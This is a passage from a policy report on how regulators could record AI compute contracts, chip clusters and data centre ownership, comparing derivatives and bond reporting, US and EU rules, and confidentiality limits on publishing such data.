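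An AI company's suppliers are in a similar position. A cloud company that builds data centres for OpenAI knows what OpenAI has promised to pay it, but may not know what OpenAI has promised to pay others. If several suppliers are relying on the same future revenue to get paid, none of them can see that from its own contract.

In December 2021, the SEC proposed making investors publicly disclose very large positions in single-company swaps, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. US regulators now receive the individual contracts. Positions spread over several countries are still hard to add up. The Risk.net article *Could global regulators miss another Archegos whale?* argues that finding them requires access to other countries' data.

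### Publishing prices: the US bond market

Derivatives repositories mainly serve regulators, but the Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE), which began in July 2002, publishes trades in US corporate bonds for everyone. Before then, investors had to phone other dealers to check whether a dealer's price was fair. Since 2005, dealers have generally had to report a trade within 15 minutes. TRACE publishes the price of each trade but not the names of the parties or the exact size of very large trades.

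The organisers added bonds in stages, so economists could compare bonds whose prices had become public with bonds whose prices had not:

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006) | Insurers' trades before and after TRACE began | Trading costs fell about 50% for bonds in TRACE and 20% for other bonds |
| Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri (2007) | 120 medium-grade bonds added in April 2003, compared with similar bonds that stayed out | Costs fell relative to the other bonds, except for rarely traded ones; trading volume did not rise |
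| Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2013) | Each stage of the rollout, including the last, mostly high-risk bonds | In the last stage, prices varied 24.7% less within a day, but trading fell 41.3% |

The 20% fall for bonds outside TRACE may have happened because investors used the published prices to judge similar bonds, in which case TRACE helped the whole market. Or costs may have been falling anyway, in which case the 50% figure overstates TRACE's effect. The second study handles this problem better because it chose matching bonds for comparison. Together, the studies are good evidence that public prices helped customers bargain with dealers. They also suggest that dealers may be less willing to hold risky bonds if everyone can see what they paid.

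It would be hard to get the same benefit from publishing the prices of compute contracts. A bond is identical for every buyer, but two compute contracts may differ in chip, location, start date and exclusivity. Removing the names from a gigawatt contract would not hide the parties, because only a few companies could sign one. Publishing prices would make more sense for short rentals of standard chips.

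### Confidential reports from private funds

Private funds are among the lenders that finance data centres, and their managers report to US regulators on Form PF. SEC-registered advisers must file it if they manage at least $150 million in private funds. The form covers the funds' investments and borrowing, but regulators keep individual filings confidential.

Researchers inside government can still publish totals. Using Form PF, Mathias Kruttli and colleagues showed in *LTCM Redux?* (2021) that hedge funds' positions in US government bonds doubled from 2018 to February 2020, reaching $2.4 trillion. The average fund with such positions cut them by close to 20% during the market turmoil of March 2020. The paper showed the public how large the risk had been without identifying the funds, but only after the crisis.

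Form PF is now likely to collect less data. The SEC and the CFTC approved a more detailed version in 2024 but have postponed it four times. CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026) postponed it most recently, to 1 July 2027, and advisers can use the old form until then. SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026) would raise the filing threshold to $1 billion and the threshold for detailed hedge fund reports from $1.5 billion to $10 billion.

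Almost half the advisers would no longer have to file, but the form would still cover over 90% of private fund assets, according to the SEC. The higher threshold may therefore matter less for AI lending than another part of the plan, which would drop some of the requirements to "look through" a fund's holdings to what lies behind them, such as the technology company whose rent repays a data centre loan.

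### A minimum record for a compute contract

No regulator collects compute contracts in a standard form. The Federal Reserve could estimate that seven large companies had made over $3 trillion of promises, but not which promises depended on one another. A record with seven fields would cover the main terms:

- **Parties:** the legal entity identifiers of the buyer, the supplier and any guarantor
- **Capacity:** megawatts, chip model and location
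- **Term:** start and end dates for each block of capacity
- **Minimum payment:** what the buyer owes each year if it uses nothing
- **Exclusivity:** whom the supplier may not serve, or whom the buyer may not buy from
- **Guarantees and loans:** who pays if a party defaults, and what the parties have lent each other
- **Linked equity:** shares, or rights to shares, that come with the contract

Both parties would report the contract under a shared number and update the report when the terms change. OpenAI's contract with the chip maker Cerebras is a good test because Cerebras described the deal when it listed its shares in May 2026. When the companies announced the deal in January, they said that Cerebras would supply 750 megawatts in stages through 2028, but they did not disclose the terms. Unnamed sources put the value at more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10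 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) later put it at more than $20 billion.

| Field | OpenAI's contract with Cerebras |
|---|---|
| Parties | OpenAI buys; Cerebras supplies and hosts the computers |
| Capacity | 750 megawatts, with an option to reach 2 gigawatts by 2030 |
| Term | Signed in December 2025; capacity arrives in stages through 2028 |
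| Minimum payment | OpenAI must buy the 750 megawatts; Cerebras values the deal at more than $20 billion |
| Exclusivity | Cerebras may not sell certain products and services to certain named competitors of OpenAI |
| Guarantees and loans | OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest |
| Linked equity | OpenAI can obtain up to 33.4 million non-voting shares for almost nothing |

Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* describes the option and OpenAI's duty to buy. The other terms come mostly from Cerebras. The record is useful overall, because a reader could learn from seven lines that OpenAI is Cerebras's customer, lender and potential shareholder, and can keep Cerebras from serving some rivals. An ownership register would show the shares at most.

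The record also needs an eighth field for the conditions under which either side can end the contract. The deal's value, "more than $20 billion", may differ from the least that OpenAI could end up paying. If Cerebras delivers capacity late or its service fails too often, OpenAI can cancel part or all of the contract. Cerebras might then have to repay the loan at once, just as it lost its largest source of expected revenue.

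Capacity is also difficult to record. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's megawatts into H100-equivalents using Nvidia's mix of chips, but Cerebras makes a very different chip, which is the size of a dinner plate and sold mainly for running finished models quickly. The record would have to include the power, the number of each kind of chip, and whether the 750 megawatts includes cooling.

The linked equity changes the real price. OpenAI has a warrant, or right to buy shares, at $0.00001 each, which comes to about $334 for all of them. BamSEC's *Cerebras Systems Inc* gives a market price of $201 on 5 June 2026, at which the shares would have been worth about $6.7 billion. According to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026), about a sixth of the shares came with the loan, and roughly another sixth depends on Cerebras keeping an average valuation of $40 billion for a month. OpenAI gets the rest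 only if it buys the full 2 gigawatts.

If the extra capacity cost the same per megawatt, 2 gigawatts would come to about $53 billion, and the shares would amount to a discount of roughly an eighth. A record that left out the warrant would overstate the cost of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI also has a similar arrangement with AMD, for up to 10% of that company.

The terms of Cerebras's contract with OpenAI are public because the contract was plainly material to Cerebras, at about 40 times its 2025 revenue. If OpenAI had to report too, a regulator could check whether both companies recorded the same obligation, as supervisors do with swaps. The same check would help with contracts that only one party mentions, which Cape Fear Advisors found to be common among Anthropic's suppliers.

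### Where the comparison with derivatives fails

Derivatives reporting depends on standard terms. Most interest rate swaps differ only in a few numbers, so a computer can match millions of them. Compute contracts contain many pages of delivery dates, service levels and conditions, and two lawyers might fill in "minimum payment" differently for the same contract. Pairing two reports on the same contract by a shared number would be easy, but agreeing on how to define each reporting field would take much longer. Even for derivatives, Europe was still revising its definitions ten years after reporting began.

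There are far fewer compute contracts than derivatives. Cape Fear counted only 18 relationships for Anthropic, while European repositories hold tens of millions of open derivatives. If the reporting threshold were $1 billion, a small team could probably read every contract and phone the companies about discrepancies. The team could also ask for the full contract along with each record, which would be impractical for swaps.

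Compute commitments also rarely cancel out, whereas much of what derivatives traders owe each other does, as happened after Lehman's failure. OpenAI's promise to pay Cerebras, for example, does not reduce what Cerebras must pay for a building. But because these commitments form chains, a simple total would count some of the same money more than once. The records would need to be linked by contract number so that a regulator could follow a payment from the developer to the lender.

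Most companies that report derivatives are banks and funds that a supervisor can already inspect. AI developers and data centre landlords generally have no such supervisor for their contracts. A regulator could also value a swap every day from market prices, but a ten-year claim on computing capacity has no market price, and its value may depend on chips that do not exist yet. A record of these contracts could show who has promised what to whom, but regulators would still have to judge whether a developer will be able to pay.

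## Reporting rules for chips, computing clusters and data centres

Several authorities have tried to count the hardware and buildings funded through compute contracts. The most direct attempt was a US rule that never took effect.

### The 2024 proposal on computing clusters

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies that trained very large models or held very large computing clusters (groups of chips linked by fast networks to work on one task). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, surveyed known developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September.

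Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold New York later used to define a frontier model. It would also have to report any cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ calculations a second, if the network linking its machines ran faster than 300 gigabits a second.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training, so the cluster threshold was about 100,000 H100s. At 8-bit precision the chip is twice as fast and 50,000 would be enough, but the proposal did not specify a precision. At full speed, a cluster at the threshold would finish a run of 10²⁶ calculations in 11.6 days. Real training runs usually reach less than half that speed, so a month is more realistic.

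BIS estimated in 2024 that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Data centres have grown a lot since then. Based on Epoch AI's figures, each of the eight buildings at the Abilene campus would probably cross the cluster threshold on its own.

Companies would have emailed BIS every quarter with a list of the training runs and clusters they planned for the next six months, so officials would have known about large clusters before anyone switched them on. BIS would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would still have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. BIS expected the companies to spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 of them.

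It is less clear how much officials would have learned about each cluster. The executive order told the department to find out where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. But the rule itself required BIS to ask only about four topics:

- training activities and how the company protected them
- who owned and possessed the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- the results of safety tests
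- other information on safety or national security

The proposal left location and computing power to questionnaires that BIS would write later. No required question covered a cluster's customers, landlord or lenders.

The threshold also applied to each cluster separately, so a neocloud with ten unconnected clusters of 40,000 H100s each would not have had to report any of its 400,000 chips. If a developer rented a large cluster, the developer would have reported the training run and the cloud company would have reported the cluster, but BIS could have matched the two reports only by asking.

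BIS based the proposal on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. It argued that makers of military equipment would soon build advanced models into their products, so the government needed to know who could develop such models and whether they were reliable and secure. Republican critics of the executive order argued that it stretched a defence production law to regulate technology. BIS had a good case for a survey of clusters, since the act explicitly covers industry studies and the bureau has long carried them out. Its legal basis for requiring quarterly reports on safety tests was more open to challenge, because these look more like permanent supervision.

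The public would have seen little of the data. The act bars officials from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had adopted a final rule, so no company had to file a quarterly report. A later president could order similar reporting under the same act, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

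### What export licences record

BIS still learns about some chips through export licence applications, which companies must file to send advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Each application names the exporter, the buyer, any intermediary, the company that will receive the goods and the end user. It also gives the quantity, value and intended use. For a single shipment, this comes much closer to recording the end user than anything Nvidia publishes.

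Licences cover only a small part of the market, however. Chips installed in the United States do not need a licence, and neither do most chips sent to close allies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended the licence requirement to exports worldwide, with exceptions for some allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

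US exporters also file an electronic record of most shipments worth more than $2,500, whether or not the shipment needs a licence. These records cover many more countries, but they omit servers that never pass through the United States. A server assembled in Taiwan and shipped straight to Malaysia does not appear in them, even if US rules require a licence for the shipment.

A licence also permits exports without requiring them, so the exporter may ship fewer chips than it covers, or none. If the end user is a cloud company, the application may not show who will rent the chips later, so officials could know where a chip is without knowing who is using it.

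### Europe's database of data centres

The European Union collects data on much smaller sites, mainly to track how much energy and water they use. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires the operator of any data centre whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts to report to a European database every year. By Epoch AI's figures, 500 kilowatts can power about 350 H100s, so the threshold is roughly 300 times lower than the one BIS proposed. Sites that serve only defence and civil protection are exempt.

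The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) specifies what the report contains. Operators give the names and contact details of the site's owner and operator, its municipality, its type and the month it opened. They also report about two dozen measurements, including power capacity, electricity and water use, floor area, renewable energy and data traffic. Each data centre on a shared campus needs a separate report, which should prevent the confusion that the name "Abilene" causes.

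The owner's name may not reveal much. The regulation defines several kinds of operator but not "owner", and it does not require operators to name the people or companies behind the owner. If Meta's Hyperion campus were in Europe, the operator could presumably name the joint venture as owner without mentioning Blue Owl's funds.

The form has no field for tenants. This is a serious gap because many sites are colocation data centres, where a landlord supplies space, power and cooling, and customers install their own servers. The regulation even allows the landlord to collect any measurements it needs from customers through an anonymous internal system.

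Operators do not have to report the number or type of AI chips either. They report "ICT capacity for servers", a score from a performance test for ordinary servers. They may look up this score using the part number of the server's central processor. The score is a poor guide to how much AI computing a site can do, because a server's AI chips do most of that work.

### What came back in the first rounds

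Operators had until September 2024 to report their data for 2023. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) found that 770 data centres had reported, 35% of an estimated 2,199. In Germany 335 of 456 reported, but in Ireland, where American technology companies have many of their European data centres, only 18 of 123 did. The study had no usable data for six countries, including Romania, Czechia and Estonia. Estonia's data was unusable because it had sent ranges instead of exact numbers.

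The 35% figure is an unreliable measure of compliance. About a fifth of the 770 sites were below the threshold or did not give their capacity. The estimated total came largely from a commercial website where operators list their sites voluntarily, and nobody knew how many of those sites were large enough to have to report.

The study counted a figure as "valid" if the operator had filled in the field (and, for some measurements, had not entered zero). By that standard, about 97% of reporting sites gave a valid figure for total energy use and 94% for power capacity, but only 73% did so for the temperature of their waste heat. Many of these figures cannot be right.

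The average site reported that its computing equipment could draw 17.1 megawatts, which seems too high. Multiplied by the number of sites that answered, that comes to about 12.3 gigawatts. The whole EU had only 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). The average site's energy use was also far too low for that capacity, equivalent to a constant 2.3 megawatts. The medians are much more plausible, at 1.3 megawatts of capacity and 0.9 megawatts of constant use. A few enormous errors, such as operators entering watts instead of kilowatts, may have distorted the average capacity.

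Reported electricity use adds up to about 15 terawatt-hours, or about 22% of the 68 terawatt-hours that InfoCom gives for all EU data centres in 2024. If 35% of sites account for that share, the missing sites were probably larger than average. Only 55 of the reporting sites had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Omitting the largest sites distorts measures of concentration much more than omitting the same number of small ones.

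Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which worked on the study, said that some operators had reported that their computing equipment used more energy than the entire site, which is impossible. He wants the database to flag such errors as soon as an operator enters them, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*.

Colocation sites, which made up 54% of those that reported, have a problem that better software will not solve. EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data centre industry's trade body, notes that their operators must report on clients' equipment that they neither own nor have access to. Clients often treat data about their servers as confidential, and their contracts may bar the operator from sharing it. Operators can easily read their own electricity meters, so the problem mostly affects server data, which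 a researcher would need to estimate compute.

In the second round of reporting, in 2025, operators reported their data for 2024. Concerns about confidentiality "compromised" this round, according to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). The Netherlands was the first country to publish its results and the most open about them, which made the remaining errors easier to see.

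### What Europe publishes

The EU directive requires data centre owners and operators to publish information about each site, including the owner's name and the power capacity, unless it is a trade secret. But the regulation that created the EU database requires the Commission and national governments to keep all of the database's information about individual sites confidential. A researcher who wants to know who owns Europe's data centres therefore has to find each operator's own publication, even though the Commission has the names in one place.

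The European Commission's online dashboard gives the public national and EU totals for the number of sites, power capacity, and energy and water use, along with average efficiency. The largest size category is "over 10 megawatts", so a 12-megawatt site and a one-gigawatt campus would fall in the same category. The dashboard does not break down any of these figures by owner. Even the consultants' 2025 study used anonymised data, which did not identify whose sites were being analysed.

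Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, pushed for the confidentiality clause, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026). Legal experts told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called it "unlawful" and asked the Commission to remove it, according to *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026).

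Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. A competitor could use detailed energy data to estimate a site's costs or how busy it is. Hiding the owner's name or the total capacity is harder to justify, because the directive already treats both as information to publish, and satellite images and permits often reveal the capacity.

The Commission approved public labels for individual data centres in September 2026. Starting in August 2027, each label will grade a data centre from A to G on how efficiently it uses energy and water, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have two months to object to the plan but cannot amend it.

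The labels will not show a site's total electricity use, according to InfoCom, and everything else in the database about a single site will stay confidential. The labels could still help researchers a little. The energy grade is based on power usage effectiveness, which is the site's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. If a permit shows that a site can draw 130 megawatts and its ratio is 1.3, about 100 megawatts is left for computing. A complete set of labels would also list the reporting sites, which would help researchers find the smaller data centres that satellite surveys miss.

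### The US energy surveys

The United States has no equivalent database. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which produces the government's energy statistics, is still testing how to collect the data. In March 2026 the EIA (2026) launched three pilot surveys of data centres, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each one about the energy use of at least one site in the region.

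The EIA's survey of companies that operate data centres covers energy sources, electricity use, and site and server characteristics. The EIA will therefore know who operates the data centres in the survey, but the topics it announced did not include tenants or owners.

The EIA explained in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that participation is voluntary because of the type of approval it used. A company can therefore refuse to answer, and if it can choose which site to describe, it may pick its most efficient one. This makes the results more useful for testing the questions than for measuring the industry.

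The agency said the pilots would finish by 30 September 2026, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). It plans to follow them with a mandatory survey, but first it has to invite public comments and get approval from the White House budget office.

The EIA already publishes good ownership data for power stations. Those with at least one megawatt of generating capacity must report on each generator every year. The EIA publishes the results by name and location, and if several companies own a generator, it lists the percentage each one owns. A similar form for data centres could show how Meta and Blue Owl's funds divide the ownership of Hyperion. The agency would not need to invent a method, though data centre companies would probably object to publication, as they did in Europe.

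### Training compute under the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained them, including the number of calculations used, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. The Commission's AI Office can ask to see this documentation but must protect confidential business information. Developers that release a model freely under an open licence are mostly exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk.

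The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the BIS threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that number or learning that the model will reach it. The Commission has to publish a list of such models, so the public can learn that a model is above the threshold, but not exactly how much compute it took.

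Officials could roughly estimate how many chips a developer used from the number of calculations and the training time. A run of 10²⁶ calculations over 30 days, with chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed, would take about 97,000 H100s. But the estimate covers only one model's training, and leaves out the chips the developer uses for other research and for serving customers. The documentation also does not have to identify the company that owned the chips or describe the contract under which the developer rented them.

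### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July. It would require large developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and undergo independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of its original supporters, has since produced a revised version.

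The policy publication Transformer compared the revised bill with two newer proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

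None of the main provisions these accounts describe requires anyone to report shareholders, chip holdings or compute contracts. A regulator might still get some of this information in the course of its work. For example, officials deciding whether to approve a model could ask how much compute was used to train it, and it would be hard to limit the growth of capabilities without knowing how much compute each developer had. But these questions would go to developers, and neoclouds and data centre landlords would not have to report anything.

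The bills also affect what states can require. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have "federalized" New York's safety law. That could have prevented the state from starting its list of AI developers' owners. According to Transformer, none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so the list should survive. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

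### Who controls the capacity

The rules differ in what they record about the parties and the chips:

| Rule | Owner | Operator | Tenant or renter | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal (never adopted) | Whoever acquired or held a large cluster | Not separately | Only if it ran a very large training run | Whether the cluster was above the threshold; more if BIS asked |
| US export licences | Buyer and recipient | Usually, as the end user | Only if the application names it | Type, quantity and value |
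| EU data centre database | Yes, but confidential | Yes, but confidential | No | No |
| EIA pilot surveys | Not an announced topic | Yes | Not an announced topic | Some questions about servers |
| EU AI Act documentation | No | No | The developer that trained the model | Calculations used in training |

Most of these gaps result from each rule's purpose. An energy agency planning for demand needs to know that a site will draw 200 megawatts, but not whose models run there. An AI safety office wants to know how powerful a model might be, and the number of calculations helps it estimate that regardless of who owns the chips.

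These data can mislead anyone studying who controls computing. Suppose a landlord owns ten European data centres of 20 megawatts each and leases them all to one cloud company. The EU database would list 200 megawatts under the landlord and none under the cloud company. If ten landlords each leased one such site to the same cloud company, the database would show ten independent owners, although one company controlled all the computing.

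The EU has a practical reason to want this information, because it is trying to reduce its dependence on American technology. Big American companies hold a large part of Europe's data centre capacity, according to SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, which also quotes the Commission as saying that non-European cloud companies are driving the current expansion. The Commission could use its database to add up the capacity those companies own, but not the capacity they lease in other companies' buildings.

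A data centre's landlord knows its tenants, so it could easily name the largest ones in an extra field. But a tenant may rent the computing to someone else. At Abilene, the landlord would name Oracle but not OpenAI, which rents the computing from Oracle.

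## Who may see reported data

A reporting rule has to specify who may see the data as well as who must report it. Outside researchers, for example, cannot use the European Commission's list of data centre owners because it is confidential.

### Four ways to handle the same reports

Suppose a government made every company with more than 10,000 AI chips report how many it owned, where they were, who rented them and at what price. It could handle the reports in four ways:

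| Who sees the reports | What an outside researcher could work out | What the researcher could not work out | Working example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Each company's share of the chips, by title and by use, and an HHI for both | Holdings below the threshold, and anything companies misreport | US data on power stations and their owners |
| Everyone, but only as totals | How many chips there are and how fast the number is growing | Any company's share, and so the HHI | The EU's data centre dashboard |
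| Approved researchers | Shares, the HHI, and which owners depend on which renters | Results that would expose one company, which the researcher could not publish | The US Census Bureau's research data centres |
| Officials only | Nothing, unless officials publish some results | Nearly everything | The Federal Reserve's data on bank loans |

Large US banks report each corporate loan of $1 million or more to the Federal Reserve every quarter. Fed staff can therefore look up which of these banks lend to a particular data centre developer. Outsiders see only the totals or research that staff publish, as with private funds' reports on Form PF.

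Companies may resist even when only a regulator will read the data. In October 2026 TikTok, X and Meta lost a court case against Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which had demanded data on how they moderate harmful content. The companies argued that collecting the data would cost millions of pounds, according to LBC's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*, but the judges said the companies had not properly explained why it would be such a burden.

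A duty to publish can also fail in practice. The Netherlands had 186 data centres above the EU's reporting threshold in late 2025, but only 44 of them had public electricity figures, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say*. The journalists who counted them also asked for data from all 27 EU countries, and many authorities refused. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) describes their complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that guarantees access to environmental information. If the complaint succeeds, researchers could get electricity figures and use them to estimate computing power. They might still not get the owners' names, which are harder to classify as environmental information.

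### How a total can expose one company

Publishing only totals does not keep each company's figure confidential when there are very few companies. Suppose three companies own all the AI chips in a country. A has 500,000, B has 300,000 and C has 200,000, and the government publishes only the total of 1 million. If C is publicly listed and discloses its number, A can subtract its own figure and C's from the total and learn that B has 300,000.

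Publishing the HHI as well makes this easier. Here it is 50² + 30² + 20², or 3,800. A knows its own share is 50%, so the other two shares must add up to 50 and their squares to 3,800 − 2,500 = 1,300. Only 30 and 20 fit, so A learns the size of both rivals without any disclosure from C, and can probably guess which is which.

A fourth company does not necessarily help. Suppose four companies have 700,000, 250,000, 30,000 and 20,000 chips. The second-largest subtracts its own chips from the total of 1 million and knows that the largest has at most 750,000, which is only 7% too high. Many statistics offices test for this with the p-percent rule. They withhold a total *T* if

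*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the largest and second-largest companies' figures. With *p* set at 10, the left side is 50,000 and the right side is 70,000, so the office would withhold the total.

Withholding one number may not be enough. If a table gives the total for Europe and for every country except Ireland, anyone can find the Irish figure by subtraction, so the statistics office has to withhold a second country's figure. The more concentrated an industry is, the less the office can safely publish about it. The FTC had the same difficulty with its study of three AI partnerships. A legislature can avoid the problem by deciding that certain figures are not confidential.

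### What approved researchers can do

The US Census Bureau lets outside researchers use companies' confidential survey answers and tax records at more than 30 secure sites, many of them at universities. Researchers submit a proposal, and the bureau checks whether the project needs confidential data, is feasible and would benefit the bureau's own statistics. If the project uses tax records, as much research on businesses does, the Internal Revenue Service must approve it too. Each researcher must also pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of secrecy. Breaking the oath carries a penalty of up to five years in prison. The approval process commonly takes six months or more.

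The data stay on the bureau's computers, and staff check every result before the researcher can take it away. They generally release statistical estimates based on many companies and refuse anything that would reveal one company's answers.

Economists have used this system to study concentration. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor and colleagues measured the largest firms' share of sales in hundreds of US industries. In the average retail industry, the top four firms' share roughly doubled between 1982 and 2012, to about 30%.

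AI chips would be harder to study this way because they have so few large owners. A researcher might calculate the HHI at the secure site but not be allowed to take the result out. The law restricts the records to statistical purposes, so antitrust officials could not use them in a case. That restriction also gives companies less reason to distort their answers.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), by contrast, researchers get data directly from the companies. The article covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform is based decides. Applicants must belong to a research institution and commit to publishing their results free of charge (European Commission, *FAQs*, 2025). They must also be independent of commercial interests and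 show that they can keep the data secure. Their research must concern "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content, or what the platform does about them.

The regulator has 80 working days to decide on the application. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request, and the platform has 15 days to ask for changes, for instance to protect trade secrets. The regulator also decides how the researchers get the data, which may be as a file or, if the data are sensitive, in a secure environment.

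It is too early to tell how well this works. By 19 May 2026, about seven months after the detailed rules took effect, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Established systems for approved access can operate on a larger scale. A French committee that controls access to confidential government data handles about 750 requests a year and covers 579 sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*.

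A system for AI ownership data could copy Article 40's requirement that platforms publish catalogues of their internal data, because researchers cannot request data they don't know exists. But the platforms also produce the data, so researchers still need other sources to check it against.

The Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA in September 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026), so researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI. They could, for example, request data on how ChatGPT affects elections. A request for the company's compute contracts would probably fail, because the contracts are hard to connect to the risks the act covers.

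### Four objections to publication

Companies often argue that publication would reveal trade secrets and weaken their bargaining position. If other customers knew what discount Google gives Anthropic, they would ask for the same, and Google would be less willing to offer it. This is a good reason to keep unit prices private, but a much weaker one to hide the parties, the length of the contract or the minimum payment, since Anthropic published all three for its largest contracts when it listed. Publication can go further in oil and mining. Countries in the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which sets disclosure standards for those industries, are supposed to publish every contract they have signed since 2021, although the government is a party to those contracts and the public often owns the resource.

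A trade-secret exemption can defeat a disclosure law if it is too easy to claim. Since 2018, Oregon has required drug makers to explain large price increases. The state publishes their reports, except for trade secrets, which it can release only if the public interest requires it. By December 2023 the companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and the state had not published any of them, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Some of those claims were presumably justified, but a company has little reason to limit its claims if the state never overrules them. A law on compute contracts could avoid this problem by listing in advance which items will be public.

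Privacy has done more than any other objection to close registers in Europe. A 2018 EU directive opened member states' registers of company owners to the public. The owner of a property company in Luxembourg asked for his details to be hidden because he often travelled to dangerous countries and feared kidnapping. On 22 November 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled the directive's provision for public access invalid. It found that the intrusion on private life was neither limited to what was strictly necessary nor proportionate (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive*, 2022). The judges were concerned that anyone could look into an owner's finances, then keep the information and pass it on. They accepted that journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data.

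William Fry's *CJEU judgment protects the privacy of beneficial owners* reports that several countries, including Ireland, suspended access to their registers after the ruling. A 2024 directive then created a narrower right of access, which governments had until July 2026 to introduce. Journalists, campaign groups and academics can use the registers if their work is connected with fighting money laundering or terrorist financing, so an economist studying who owns AI companies would have trouble qualifying. The register normally has 12 working days to check whether an applicant's work meets this condition.

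But the ruling protects people, and most large investors in AI are companies and funds. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, for example, is not personal data. A European register could therefore show corporate owners to everyone and restrict access to the names of individuals. The public would still not see some important owners, such as founders who control a company through special shares.

Data centres are also plausible targets for sabotage, theft and cyberattacks. Floor plans, guard schedules and details of network equipment could help an attacker, but measuring ownership doesn't require them. The owner's name and the power capacity would help much less, since the largest sites are already easy to find. The United States publishes the location and capacity of its power stations, which are at least as critical.

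Naming tenants carries more risk, because knowing which building holds a developer's model weights would help a thief steal them. A government could reduce this risk by publishing how much capacity each tenant rents in total, without saying where. Those totals would be enough to calculate an HHI by use.

The last objection is that published prices can help sellers avoid competing. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that customers would find better deals. Within a year, the average price of the grades it covered had risen by 15% to 20%. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that neither stronger demand nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise. More likely, each company could now see and match its rivals' discounts,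 so offering a discount no longer won many customers.

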